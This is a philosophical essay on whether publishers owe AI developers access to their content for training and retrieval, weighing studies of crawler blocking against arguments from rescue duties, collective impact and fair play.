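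Text from a site that blocks crawlers can still reach models through archived copies and other websites. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of Common Crawl pages filtered for educational value. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of its text from before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from the same pages. The blocks came too late to affect those copies. Other websites also republish articles or report the same facts. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI News Audit 2026* (2026) found that when AI models looked for paywalled Canadian news stories, they found free versions of most of them elsewhere.

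A block can still clearly affect which sites a chatbot cites. In one sample from Goodie's *AEO Research & Frameworks*, ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the New York Times and Claude cited it once, while Grok cited it 37,642 times. But the broadcaster CNBC blocked OpenAI's training, search and user-triggered crawlers and still appeared 1,298 times in the AI citations collected for BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often by AI?* Both firms work in marketing, and citations are only a rough measure of what a model has learned, since a chatbot that never cites the Times may have taken the same story from a site that summarised it.

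Developers can also filter out bad sources, so the mix of sites open to crawlers differs from the mix in a model's training data. FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes, gives some idea of what remains after filtering. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that text from news outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% of its tokens in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. This large relative fall fits the argument, but these outlets supplied less than half a percent of the text even before the recent wave of blocking. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that the share from strongly partisan sites rose, by amounts that varied widely between their measures, but they do not claim that blocking caused the rise.

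The measured educational quality of FineWeb has not declined. The share of it good enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. But a model scored the text on how useful it would be for teaching, not on whether it contained factual errors.

### Training a model without the blocked sites

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) tests directly whether the missing text makes a model worse. It compares two models with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, and the other on a version without the documents that site owners had put off limits to AI crawlers as of January 2025. Leaving out those documents removed 8% of the text, and the sites that lost the most pages were mainly about news, science and health.

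The two models did about equally well on general knowledge, with the one trained on everything averaging 42.5% over ten standard tests and the one trained without the blocked sites averaging 42.8%. A third model, for which the team also removed 1,158 news publishers, including those that had not opted out, averaged 42.6%. The team saw no drop even on questions about political claims and about facts that change over time, where news should help most. They think that republished articles and other sources made up for the missing sites. Their search of the data supports this, since removing the blocked sites only reduced the share of documents containing long passages that also appear on the New York Times website from 0.354% to 0.267%.

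The model trained without the blocked sites did worse on some specialised tests. It was less accurate on facts of the kind found in tables and lists, and worse at identifying false statements written to fool language models.

The team also found a loss in medicine. They took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without text from blocked medical sites. The medical text raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on claims about science and public health from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding blocked news or science sites instead changed these scores by at most 1.1 points, so the medical gain is probably real, but it is small. There was almost no gain in a shorter run, where the model had trained on only 90 billion tokens before they added the medical text.

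Fan and colleagues also report a loss of facts specific to one newspaper. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions drawn from New York Times articles, the model trained on everything got 28.9% right, and the model trained without the blocked sites got 27.5%. The difference is 14 questions, which could easily be due to chance.

This experiment is the best evidence so far on how opt-outs affect training, and it gives the argument little support. The medical publisher would be only one of the sites behind a gain of about two points, and how much blame it could bear for its share of such a loss is a separate moral question. But the models were very small. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, all three scored about 32%, when guessing would give 25%. Models this weak have learned few rare facts, so they have few to lose. A larger model can learn more from a single document, so the loss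 might be greater. Fan and colleagues leave that question open, and their data predate nearly two years of changes to robots.txt files.

The experiment did not cover retrieval, on which chatbots depend for this morning's news.

### False claims and missing pages

A chatbot can do well in exams and still repeat a false rumour. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests for this by asking chatbots about claims it knows to be false. In a 2025 audit that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite, 28% of the answers from 11 leading models contained false information. The rate for everyday questions is probably much lower, because NewsGuard chooses the false claims and words some of its prompts like someone trying to spread them.

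The audit also can't show that blocking caused the errors. A model may repeat a falsehood because it found only bad sources, misjudged good ones, or accepted a false assumption in the question.

Researchers disagree most sharply about the Pravda network, a group of around 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Few people visit these sites, so some researchers suspect that the operators are deliberately publishing falsehoods for crawlers to collect and AI models to pick up, a tactic known as LLM grooming. In March 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers and sometimes cited the network's pages.

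Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found much less of this. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, mostly with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. They blame data voids, subjects on which reliable information is scarce. A chatbot that searches for an obscure rumour may find only propaganda if no serious outlet has covered it.

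The two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist can flood the web on purpose and succeed mainly where nobody else has written anything. The choice and wording of the questions probably account for some of the difference between 33% and 5%. Both tests are from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models.

If data voids are the main problem, unblocking every site would often change nothing, because no reliable outlet has covered the rumour and somebody would have to write the missing page. But if a fact-checking site has refuted the rumour and blocks crawlers, a chatbot may find the rumour and miss the refutation. Neither test measured how often that happens, so neither shows that blocking spreads propaganda. Where it does happen, the site could solve the problem by allowing retrieval, even if it still refused training.

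### Subjects with many sources and subjects with one

The effect of a publisher's refusal depends on how many other reliable sites cover the same subject and stay open. Suppose each reliable site has a 50% chance of blocking a given crawler, which is close to the rate at which reputable news sites block GPTBot, and that the sites decide independently. If k reliable sites cover a subject, the chance that all of them are closed is

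(1/2)^k

For a subject with ten reliable sites, that is about 0.1%. With five sites it is 3%, with two 25%, and with one 50%.

Publishers do not decide independently whether to block AI crawlers. News Corp, for example, owns Dow Jones, The Times of London and several Australian newspapers, and Deck lists many of its titles among those that bar all bots by default. If one company owns the only five newspapers that cover a subject, that subject may in effect have a single source. Copying reduces the loss, since a fact from a closed site often turns up on an open one.

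Many sites list the side effects of aspirin, so chatbots' answers would hardly change if one publisher blocked crawlers. But a small town's newspaper may be the only outlet that sends a reporter to council meetings, and a charity may publish the only checked advice on vaccines in a language with few speakers. If either blocks both training and retrieval, chatbots may have no reliable source on the subject, and anyone who wants to mislead people about it would have little competition.

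Publishers have a commercial reason to close the pages that would be hardest to replace. FT Strategies describes one strategy of leaving commodity coverage open to crawlers and restricting premium sections and archives, which helps a publisher protect its most distinctive work. A medical publisher using this strategy would leave open its aspirin page, which has facts chatbots can get elsewhere, and reserve its guide to a rare disease for developers that buy a licence.

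## The duty to prevent harm when each contribution is small

A publisher that blocks AI crawlers from the only current guide to a rare disease could spare some patients an outdated treatment by changing a few lines in a file. The simplest argument for a duty to give access generalises from cases like this.

1. People rely on AI models for advice on serious matters such as their health.
2. When models lack reliable content, some of their answers contain errors that seriously harm people.
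3. A knowledge producer can prevent some of this harm at modest cost by giving models access to its content.
4. Anyone who can prevent serious harm at modest cost ought to do so.
5. Therefore, the producer ought to give models access.

On this argument, the publisher's duty is like that of a passer-by who happens to be able to help. It does not depend on any debt to developers or promise to the public.

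### The moral premise

The fourth premise is best known from Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which is about refugees who were then dying in East Bengal. In Singer's example, someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even though it will muddy his clothes. Singer draws two principles from such cases. The strong one requires people to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The moderate one requires them to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. The victim's distance is irrelevant under either principle, so it would not matter that the publisher never meets the patient.

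A publisher could avoid the duty under the moderate principle by pointing out that the money it would lose pays for checking medical facts, which is morally significant. Singer later conceded that this principle makes the duty too easy to avoid. The strong principle, which he prefers, would require the publisher to compare the harm it could prevent with the good the money does.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends a similar duty in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), without Singer's sympathy for utilitarianism. For Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. One such rule requires people to prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, when they can do so by making a slight or even moderate sacrifice. Whether a sacrifice is moderate depends partly on what the person has already given up, so the rule does not make unlimited demands on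 someone who keeps meeting people in need.

On Scanlon's approach, the strength of the complaint against a publisher depends on how one describes the victim. The child in the pond is one person in great danger, whereas a publisher usually faces many users, each with a tiny risk of a harmful answer. If each user's complaint shrinks with the risk, it may be too weak to outweigh the publisher's lost income. But the complaint is very strong if the one that counts is that of the person who eventually takes the wrong dose. The choice between these descriptions matters less for a rare disease, because each patient who asks about it faces a considerable risk.

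### The factual premises

People plainly ask chatbots about their health. The first premise also requires that some of them act on the answers without checking. Some almost certainly do, but the number is difficult to estimate. The second premise is plausible, although the best test of blocking used small models and found only small losses.

The third premise is the weak point, because it applies a claim about reliable content as a whole to a single producer. If every medical publisher shut out AI models, many answers might get worse, yet a single publisher might change nothing by opening its own site.

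"Modest cost" is also vague. *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?*, a paper on the duty to assist, distinguishes costs to the helper, costs to the person helped and costs to ideals. A publisher's lost income is a cost to the helper. Patients, the people helped, could be harmed if better answers led them to stop seeing a doctor. A publisher might also count losing control over how its advice appears as a cost to an editorial ideal.

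Singer anticipated part of the objection about single producers. A bystander at the pond is no less obliged to help because others are doing nothing. Someone also cannot refuse to give more than £5 by arguing that £5 from everybody would be enough, since not everybody will give it. By the same reasoning, a publisher cannot excuse itself by saying that its pages would not be needed if all other medical sites were open.

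But Singer also accepts that how much a person ought to give depends partly on what others have given or can be expected to give. A child who has already been pulled out of the pond does not need a second rescuer. If dozens of good aspirin pages are open, Singer's principle gives the publisher little reason to add another.

### One source among many

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the gain of about two points on medical questions came from all the blocked medical sites together. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects dividing the credit for a joint result equally among its contributors. If a hundred sites produced the gain, that method would make each responsible for a hundredth of it. Kagan uses an example from Parfit (1984) in which five people together save 25 lives, but four of them would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person could justify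 joining the group instead of saving one other person who will otherwise die. That is the wrong choice, because the other four would have saved all 25 without her.

Parfit had another reply to people who think their contribution is too small to matter. Nefsky (2023) retells Parfit's desert example in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*. Ten thousand people can each put a pint of water into a cart, which will share the water among ten thousand men suffering from thirst. One pint gives each man an extra drop, which he would not notice. Parfit held that effects too small to perceive can still count morally, and over ten thousand people they add up. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raises the same issue about the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal toxic leak, after which many people suffered effects that were slightly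 harmful but allegedly imperceptible.

Kagan doubts that this works for pain, since a pain can't be worse without feeling worse. He argues that a long series of small steps must contain at least one that people can notice. If a thousand switches take a victim from no pain to agony, his answer to "are you in pain?" must change at some switch, or he would still answer no at the end. Anyone who throws a switch therefore has some chance of making a real difference.

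Chatbot errors fit Kagan's account better than Parfit's. One page may change a model's parameters by an amount nobody could detect, but the answer a patient receives gives either the right dose or the wrong one. If the page lowers the error rate by one in a million, it corrects about one answer in a million rather than making all of them imperceptibly better, and the person who gets the corrected answer may benefit greatly. A publisher therefore can't dismiss the page's effect just because the average user would never notice it.

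Kagan's main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a shopper who does not know how many have sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore one more chicken raised and killed, and the shopper should decide as if the butcher ordered each bird separately.

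In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) shows that this calculation fails when there is a large buffer. A man prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and will print more only if sales exceed 18,000. Sales are almost certain to stay well below that threshold, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is practically zero, whereas Kagan's reasoning suggests that each extra sale leads, on average, to about one extra shirt.

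Subjects with many good sources have a buffer too. Take a chatbot that answers a question correctly as long as at least one reliable site on the subject is open. As before, each site has an independent 50% chance of being closed. If there are k sites, any one of them makes the difference only when all the others are closed, and the probability of that is

(1/2)^(k − 1)

The probability that opening a site prevents the wrong answer is 1 if it is the only site and about 0.2% if it is one of ten. If the wrong answer would cause 50 serious harms a year, opening one of ten sites prevents about 0.1 of them in expectation, whereas dividing the harms equally would credit each site with five. With a hundred sites, the expected effect is practically zero. Opening a site prevents more harm in expectation if publishers tend to block together.

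Kagan grants that a shopper who knew that one more purchase would not trigger an order would have no reason of this kind to refrain. Shoppers almost never know this, but publishers can often find out something similar. They can read other sites' robots.txt files and ask chatbots about the drug. These checks miss private licences and servers that refuse crawlers, but a publisher can usually learn from them whether many others already supply material on its subject.

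A contribution can also fail because too few other people contribute. Freiman (2024) describes a town that could prevent a flood by building a levee, and a resident who knows that far too few people are helping for her work to make a difference. Supplying a page for training can be futile in the same way, since a model may not learn a rare fact from one document. But one page can be enough to correct an answer if the model retrieves it when responding.

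### Helping without making a difference

In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky (2016) argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. Voters in a large election often think that their votes help their candidate win, even though they do not expect one vote to decide the result. Nefsky thinks they are right. However, she does not count every causal contribution as help, because some are superfluous.

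A contribution is plausibly not superfluous as long as the outcome could still fail for lack of such contributions. On that test, opening one of five sites on a neglected subject helps, even if the other four turn out to be enough, but opening the thousandth page about aspirin does not. Even the claim about the neglected subject is controversial, and Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* criticises Nefsky's solution. If every patient gets the same answers whether or not the publisher opens its site, it is hard to see what the publisher's help has achieved.

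Some philosophers appeal instead to the value of taking part in a joint effort. Nefsky objects that adding a pint to the water cart counts as doing one's part in relieving thirst only if the pint helps. If adding the pint is valuable because it expresses concern, holding up a supportive banner would be just as good. A publisher could express concern in the same way, by issuing a statement in favour of accurate AI while withholding its pages from AI training.

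In *It's Not My Fault*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) surveys moral principles and finds none that obliges individuals to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions. He concludes that driving a car that wastes petrol just for fun is not wrong, although he allows that not driving may be morally better. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) defend this conclusion in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* against several objections, including the claim that such drives have negative expected value.

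A publisher could also argue that if drivers may add to a harm, publishers may certainly decline to reduce one. This is a good reply for the aspirin page, but it fails for the only guide to a rare disease, because Sinnott-Armstrong's driver is one of a vast number of people whose actions have similar effects, whereas no one else publishes such a guide.

In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky accepts that a single drive may be permissible but rejects the conclusion that drivers have no obligations. She compares Ms Lavish, who flies often, has an indoor swimming pool and drives for fun most Sundays, with Ms Green, who lives in a tiny apartment and occasionally drives to the woods. One of Green's drives may have the same expected harm and benefit as one of Lavish's, so if we judge each drive by its expected value, either both are wrong or neither is. Nefsky finds both results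 implausible and proposes an imperfect obligation to keep one's emissions low enough over time.

Suppose a large publisher closes off everything it publishes, while a small charity gives away nearly all its advice and charges for one leaflet. Closing off a single page might do equally little harm in either case. But the publisher could still be breaching an imperfect duty to help keep the public well informed, and the charity not, because that duty concerns what each does over the years.

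### A worked example

A publisher that wants to apply the rescue argument needs four estimates: how many questions people ask chatbots about the subject each year, how much access to its pages would lower the error rate, what share of errors do serious harm, and how much income it would lose by granting access. The drop in the error rate is measured against chatbots that already have access to the open sites. Multiplying the first three estimates gives the number of serious harms that access would prevent in a year.

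All the figures below are invented. They only show how the reasoning works.

| | Aspirin | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a year | 20 million | 20,000 |
| Fall in error rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Wrong answers prevented | 20 | 4,000 |
| Share of wrong answers that do serious harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Serious harms prevented a year | 0.02 | 4 |
| Income lost a year | $200,000 | $20,000 |
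| Cost per serious harm prevented | $10 million | $5,000 |

People ask about aspirin a thousand times as often, but opening the rare disease guide prevents 200 times as many serious harms. Opening the aspirin pages would prevent one serious harm every 50 years, and the publisher could almost certainly do more good by spending $200,000 a year on something else. Opening the guide would cost $5,000 per serious harm prevented, so keeping it closed would be hard to defend.

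This result depends mostly on how much access lowers the error rate, which is the figure publishers know least about. If access to the aspirin pages lowered the error rate by one in 10,000, it would prevent two serious harms a year at a cost of $100,000 each, and the publisher would have to think seriously about whether to grant it. If a patients' group already published most of the rare disease guide on an open website, access to the guide might lower the error rate by only one in 5,000, and each serious harm prevented would then cost $5 million.

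### Harm that passes through a developer

The developer could prevent much of this harm itself by buying a licence, warning users that its information on the disease may be out of date, or having the chatbot refer them to a specialist. A publisher may therefore conclude that the problem is not its responsibility.

Singer answered a similar excuse for not giving to famine relief, that aid is the government's responsibility. He replied that people who refuse to give are leaving others to suffer unless there is a definite probability that their refusal will bring about government action, and that the burden of proof is on those who refuse.

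Publishers can sometimes meet this burden. Microsoft agreed to pay for Harvard's health content, and a publisher that has already given its content away has little left to sell. Holding out for a licence may therefore lead to both access and money for more checking. But a developer may never negotiate over a guide to one rare disease, in which case refusal earns nothing and patients keep getting the old treatment.

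The rescue principle allows a rescuer to ask for payment. A man who ruins his suit saving a child from the pond may ask the child's rich uncle to replace it, but he may not delay the rescue until the uncle agrees. Similarly, a clinic may charge developers for its guide. If they refuse to pay and the clinic can easily afford the loss, then under this principle it would be wrong to withhold the guide and leave patients at risk.

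### Where the duty would stop

A clinic that opened its guide could go on to translate it, rewrite it in a form better suited to training, and commission guides to other neglected diseases. Each step might prevent serious harm at a modest further cost, so the argument for the first step seems to justify the next. *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the general objection to theories that always require the best outcome, which is that they would require someone to die if that saved two other people and would never let anyone just relax.

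Singer largely accepts such demands. On his strong principle, people ought to give until giving more would cause them and their dependents as much suffering as it relieved. He sees this as a criticism of ordinary standards, not of his argument.

Weaker principles limit how much people must give up. In *How Much for the Child?*, Barry (2012) argues that people are ordinarily required to make only a moderate sacrifice, even to save a child dying in front of them, and treats cases that seem to demand much more as special. Scanlon's principle takes earlier rescues into account, so it would require less of a publisher that has kept its pages free for twenty years. Either principle could require the clinic to open a guide it has already written without requiring it to write ten more.

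Small burdens also add up. One crawler visit puts almost no load on a website, but many together slowed BMJ's journal sites. Developers who want publishers to take tiny benefits seriously because there are so many of them must accept the same reasoning about tiny burdens.

### When access does harm

Better answers can encourage people to rely on chatbots more. If 1,000 people act on a chatbot's advice and 10% of the answers are wrong, 100 people act on an error. If the error rate falls to 8% but 1,500 people trust the chatbot enough to act, the number rises to 120. The additional 500 people may be worse off if they would otherwise have asked a pharmacist, and better off if they would have guessed.

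Access can also harm the publisher's own readers by reducing the money for checking. Suppose the $200,000 lost on the aspirin pages would have paid for two editors, and that without them readers meet an error in one more of every 10,000 visits to the publisher's site. With 10 million visits a year, readers would meet 1,000 more errors. If one in 1,000 of these errors does serious harm, losing the editors would cause one serious harm a year, 50 times as many as access to the aspirin pages prevents. In proportion, losing $20,000 on the rare disease guide would cause 0.1 serious harms a year, compared with the four that access prevents.

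If the losses put the publisher out of business, chatbots would also lose its future updates. Singer allows for this sort of effect when he says that a country giving away 40% of its national product might slow its economy so much that it ended up giving less than if it had given 25%. A duty to prevent harm cannot require a publisher to destroy its means of preventing harm. But the publisher needs evidence that allowing access would put it out of business. Zhao and Berman's finding that large publishers lost visits after blocking crawlers suggests that some would lose little by letting them in.

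### Who still has a duty

The rescue argument works for a producer that has information chatbots can hardly get elsewhere, could prevent serious harm by sharing it, and could do so without giving up too much. The clinic with the only current guide to a rare disease meets all three conditions. Letting chatbots retrieve the guide would usually be enough, and giving it to a public health site they already use might be too.

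The medical publisher has no such duty for its aspirin pages, but it may have one for a few other pages, for a limited time. If it is the first to report that two common drugs are dangerous together, it may be the only source for several days, until drug agencies and newspapers repeat the warning. An open safety notice during those days could prevent more harm than years of access to the rest of the site, and the publisher could still charge for everything else.

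## The duty to give back for benefits received

A clinic could have a duty to prevent harm even if it had never used AI. Another argument for giving training crawlers access depends on what producers gain from AI. The medical publisher's editors may use a chatbot to summarise new trials, translate pages and put doctors' drafts into plain English. The chatbot learned to do this from a huge amount of other people's writing, some of it from other medical publishers. If the publisher blocks every training crawler, it seems to be helping itself to other people's work while refusing to share its own.

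The argument runs as follows.

1. Knowledge producers use AI models and gain from them.
2. The models exist because a great many people's work went into their training.
3. Making models in this way is a cooperative scheme.
4. Anyone who accepts the benefits of a cooperative scheme owes a share of its burdens.
5. A producer's share is to let models learn from its content.
6. Therefore, a producer that uses AI and withholds its content is free riding, and ought to give access.

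The first two premises are fairly secure. In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, Williams (2026) argues that under real economic pressure, only someone with an extreme ideological commitment would refuse to use AI. Williams also argues that large language models could not exist without the knowledge people have built up and shared, and cites research suggesting that training text would be a major model's largest cost if developers had to pay for the work of producing it.

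People may also be tempted to free ride. *The Price of Ignorance* (2026) considers people who can have their data removed from a trained model. It treats the model's accuracy as a public good, which benefits every user whether or not they contribute. Each person gains privacy by withdrawing and can hope that enough others will leave their data in. Those who care least about accuracy have the strongest reason to withdraw. The paper's remedy is to pay people to stay, which a developer could do even if no one had a duty to contribute. The argument for a duty needs its fourth premise to show that withholding is wrong.

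### The principle of fair play

A passenger who rides a train without a ticket may cost the railway nothing, because the train would have run anyway. Most people think she has still wronged the passengers who paid. The principle of fair play is meant to explain why.

Simmons's *The Principle of Fair Play* (1979) traces the modern form of this principle to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In 1955 Hart wrote that when people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict their freedom, those who have obeyed the rules have a right to similar obedience from those who have benefited. John Rawls added conditions in 1964. The scheme must be just and benefit its members. It must need the cooperation of everyone or nearly everyone, cooperating must require some sacrifice, and people must be able to enjoy the benefits without cooperating. Someone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme then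 has a duty to do his part.

Rawls limits the duty to give back to schemes that need nearly everyone's cooperation. This would exclude AI training, because Fan and colleagues found no general loss after removing 8% of their training text. But Simmons rejects this limit. Suppose a community bans watering lawns in the evening to maintain water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the residents watered. A resident who secretly waters his lawn harms nobody but takes advantage of neighbours who obey the ban.

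If Simmons is right, this argument applies to cases that the duty to prevent harm does not. The medical publisher could not excuse itself by pointing to the dozens of other sites with good aspirin pages, any more than the passenger could by pointing to all the people who bought tickets.

Robert Nozick's best-known objection, from 1974, is that the principle would let people impose debts on others. In his example, a man's 364 neighbours set up a public address system and assign each resident one day a year to play records, read the news and tell stories. The man sometimes opens his window to listen and enjoys it. His turn comes after 138 days. Nozick thinks he need not take it, because he may reasonably prefer to have neither the entertainment nor the day's work.

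One problem is that the man gains so little from the broadcasts. Simmons suggests that a fair share of the burdens is proportional to the benefits, so a man who barely listens might owe an hour of broadcasting while the enthusiasts owe a day and a half. The more serious problem is that his neighbours built the scheme around him without giving him a say.

### Accepting a benefit and merely receiving it

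Simmons answers that the principle applies only to people who accept benefits. If a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger, the man has received a benefit but has not accepted it. To accept a benefit, a person must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly.

Simmons imagines a neighbourhood with foul tap water, where most residents vote to dig a well. One resident, Jones, angrily refuses to take part. Once the others have dug and paid for the well, he takes water home from it every night. Jones never agreed to the scheme, but he has gone out of his way to benefit from it, and Simmons thinks he owes his share.

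Simmons calls the water a readily available benefit, one that Jones could easily have done without. The public address system provides an open benefit, which the man could avoid only by changing how he lives. People who receive open benefits have usually not accepted them. They accept such benefits only if they understand that these come from a cooperative scheme and think them worth the burden of contributing.

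Producers get both kinds of benefit from AI. An editor who asks a chatbot for a translation resembles Jones at the well. A publisher whose search engine, email program and office software all acquired AI features in an update is closer to the man with the public address system. Williams's remark about how hard it has become to refuse AI supports the first premise of the argument but weakens the case for acceptance, because using a benefit is weaker evidence of accepting it when the benefit is hard to avoid.

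Even the editor may not have accepted the benefit in Simmons's sense. She may regard the chatbot as a product that her publisher buys from a company, and not know that it depends on a cooperative scheme, if it does. The publisher has also paid for it, and a customer who buys a loaf of bread does not normally owe anything to the farmers who grew the wheat.

A fair objection is that the farmers were paid and most of the writers were not. That gives the publisher a reason to support paying writers, or perhaps to stop buying the product. Letting the same developer use the publisher's pages for free would only add another unpaid contributor.

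### Benefits nobody can do without

In *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice* (2020), the political philosopher George Klosko thinks that people sometimes owe something for benefits they haven't accepted. He gives the example of Anne, whose fellow citizens bear considerable burdens to defend the country. She never asked for the protection and cannot refuse it. But she could hardly live a decent life without it, so we may presume that she would want it even if it demanded a lot of her, and she owes her fellow citizens a share of the effort. Klosko sets three conditions for such obligations. The benefit must be worth the burden on the recipient and indispensable to a satisfactory life, and the scheme must distribute its benefits and burdens fairly.

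AI does not clearly meet any of these conditions for a publisher. It is useful, but publishers checked drug doses without it a few years ago. It might become indispensable if, say, competitors used it to check ten times as many pages. Even then, Klosko's argument would fit AI poorly, because it is meant for goods from which nobody can be excluded, such as the national defense that protects Anne. An AI developer can cut off a customer who does not pay.

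Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, asks whether someone who owes a return may choose what it is, a question that matters more for the fifth premise. In one example, John runs on paths that his neighbours clean every Saturday. He does not help clean them, but he bakes his neighbours cakes every week, which they enjoy. Some philosophers conclude that people who benefit from a scheme can repay it in their own way.

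Klosko agrees for many schemes but not for all. A guest at a potluck supper who would rather play the cello than bring a dish can ask the organisers, and stay away if they refuse. A public radio station cannot insist that each listener owes $10 a month, since listeners value its programmes differently and could live without them. But national defence would collapse if everyone chose their own contribution, and people tend to overrate what they do themselves, so citizens should settle the rules for it democratically and then follow them.

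A commercial chatbot resembles the potluck because the developer, like the organiser, sets the terms, usually a subscription. A developer could instead require publishers to open their sites to its crawler before using the product, and a publisher that agreed and then kept its site closed would be cheating. Without such terms, a publisher that pays its bill has done what the developer asked. No democratic body has decided that users of AI must also supply training data.

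Klosko also thinks that a demand is fair only if the recipient gains at least as much as the return would cost. Suppose that AI saves the medical publisher $70,000 in staff time each year and costs $10,000 in subscriptions, leaving a net gain of $60,000. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones for lost income.) That gain would cover the $20,000 a year it would cost to open the rare disease guide, but it is far less than the $200,000 it would cost to open the aspirin pages.

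The limit would be even lower if chatbots also drew away readers worth $50,000 a year, whatever the publisher did with its own pages. Its net gain would then be $10,000, too little to justify demanding even the guide. Developers could reply that a business has no right to protection from competition. But fair play is supposed to apply to schemes that benefit their members, so a publisher that AI leaves worse off overall owes little in return.

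Past contributions also count. The publisher's pages may have been open for twenty years, and developers trained on them without asking. The publisher may have done its share before it used a chatbot.

### Whether AI development is a cooperative scheme

Jones's neighbours met, voted, dug the well and paid for it together. The people whose writing trained the first chatbots did nothing comparable. Someone who answered questions about medicines on a forum in 2009 was cooperating with the other people on the forum, but she did not know that a company would later train a model on her answers, and she was not following any rule about supplying training data. According to Klosko, Simmons thinks fair play requires a strong and conscious sense of cooperation, which Simmons does not find even in large states. Training on collected web pages is much further from that standard than large states are.

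For Williams, the cooperation is among researchers, who build an information commons of science and scholarship by publishing, checking and correcting one another's work. Williams calls AI companies "defectors" from this commons because they turn its wealth into private gain. Their executives hope for trillions of dollars in revenue, Williams points out, while the people who built the commons have so far received a few billion at most, mainly from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors.

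On this view, the medical publisher may well owe something for the research it uses every day. But it owes this to other researchers and publishers, and it can give back by publishing reliable work and correcting its mistakes. Supplying training data to a company that takes from the commons is not obviously a way of giving back to the people who maintain the commons.

Williams considers the reply that AI also gives something back, such as new mathematical results. AI companies might then resemble fertiliser makers, who sell farmers a product that greatly improves their harvests. Williams is wary of the comparison, partly because most scholars do not work for profit while the sellers hope to make fortunes. Even if the comparison holds, it gives little support to a duty to give back, since a farmer who has paid for fertiliser does not owe its maker part of the harvest.

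In Hart's version, the duty is owed to the people who have carried the burden. A developer has spent a lot of money, but it did so to sell a product. A rival medical publisher has a better complaint. Suppose it leaves its site open to every crawler and loses readers as a result, while our publisher blocks all crawlers and works with a chatbot that learned from the rival's pages. The rival can say, with some justice, that our publisher saves money at its expense. The strength of that complaint depends on why the rival stays open. If it does so to appear in chatbots' answers and attract readers, it is pursuing its own interest rather than making a sacrifice for a common good.

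The unequal division of the gains also matters. Rawls holds that an unjust scheme creates no duty of fair play. Simmons thinks it can, but that those who receive the largest share of the benefits owe the largest share of the burdens. On his view, if AI development is a cooperative scheme, developers would owe the most, and a small publisher that occasionally uses a chatbot would owe very little.

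### Free, open and public models

A publisher that uses a free chatbot has paid no money for it, so it is not in the position of a customer who has bought a loaf. But Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, argue that users often give their data in exchange for free access, because developers may use their conversations for further training. A company can also end free access whenever it likes, as Alibaba did with the free version of Qwen Code, a programming tool, so a free chatbot is often more like a free sample than a shared resource.

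Models with open weights are a harder case. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone may download them, and one person's copy takes nothing from anyone else. But running a large model requires expensive hardware. Tan and colleagues compare such a model to a free library so large that most visitors must hire a private guide to find a book. The developer may also put restrictions in the licence or keep its next model closed. A publisher that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has accepted something valuable without paying the developer. If it owes thanks, it seems to owe them for a gift, and gifts do not usually oblige the recipient to give a particular thing in return.

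The principle of fair play applies most strongly to public models, which public institutions build or support for everyone's use. Tan and colleagues' examples include OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions that is developing fully open models on publicly funded supercomputers. Another is the Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit that uses computing power donated in several countries to offer free access to models such as Switzerland's Apertus. Such projects have no owner who keeps the profits, and taxpayers and donors bear real costs. A publisher that used one of these models every day but refused to contribute anything would closely resemble Jones.

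The publisher could still choose how to contribute. It might pay towards the computing, test the model's medical answers or supply some of its pages. If it supplied pages and the project published them in an open collection, as many such projects do, commercial developers could copy them too. Tan and colleagues warn that work people contribute to open projects often benefits companies whose own models are closed. A publisher that would gladly help a public model may therefore have a good reason to withhold its text.

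Some writers argue that the debt runs the other way. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue that because AI models learn from knowledge the public produced, everyone should have access to what the models can do. They compare models to public libraries, which lend to rich and poor alike, and point out that patents and copyrights expire, so knowledge eventually returns to the public.

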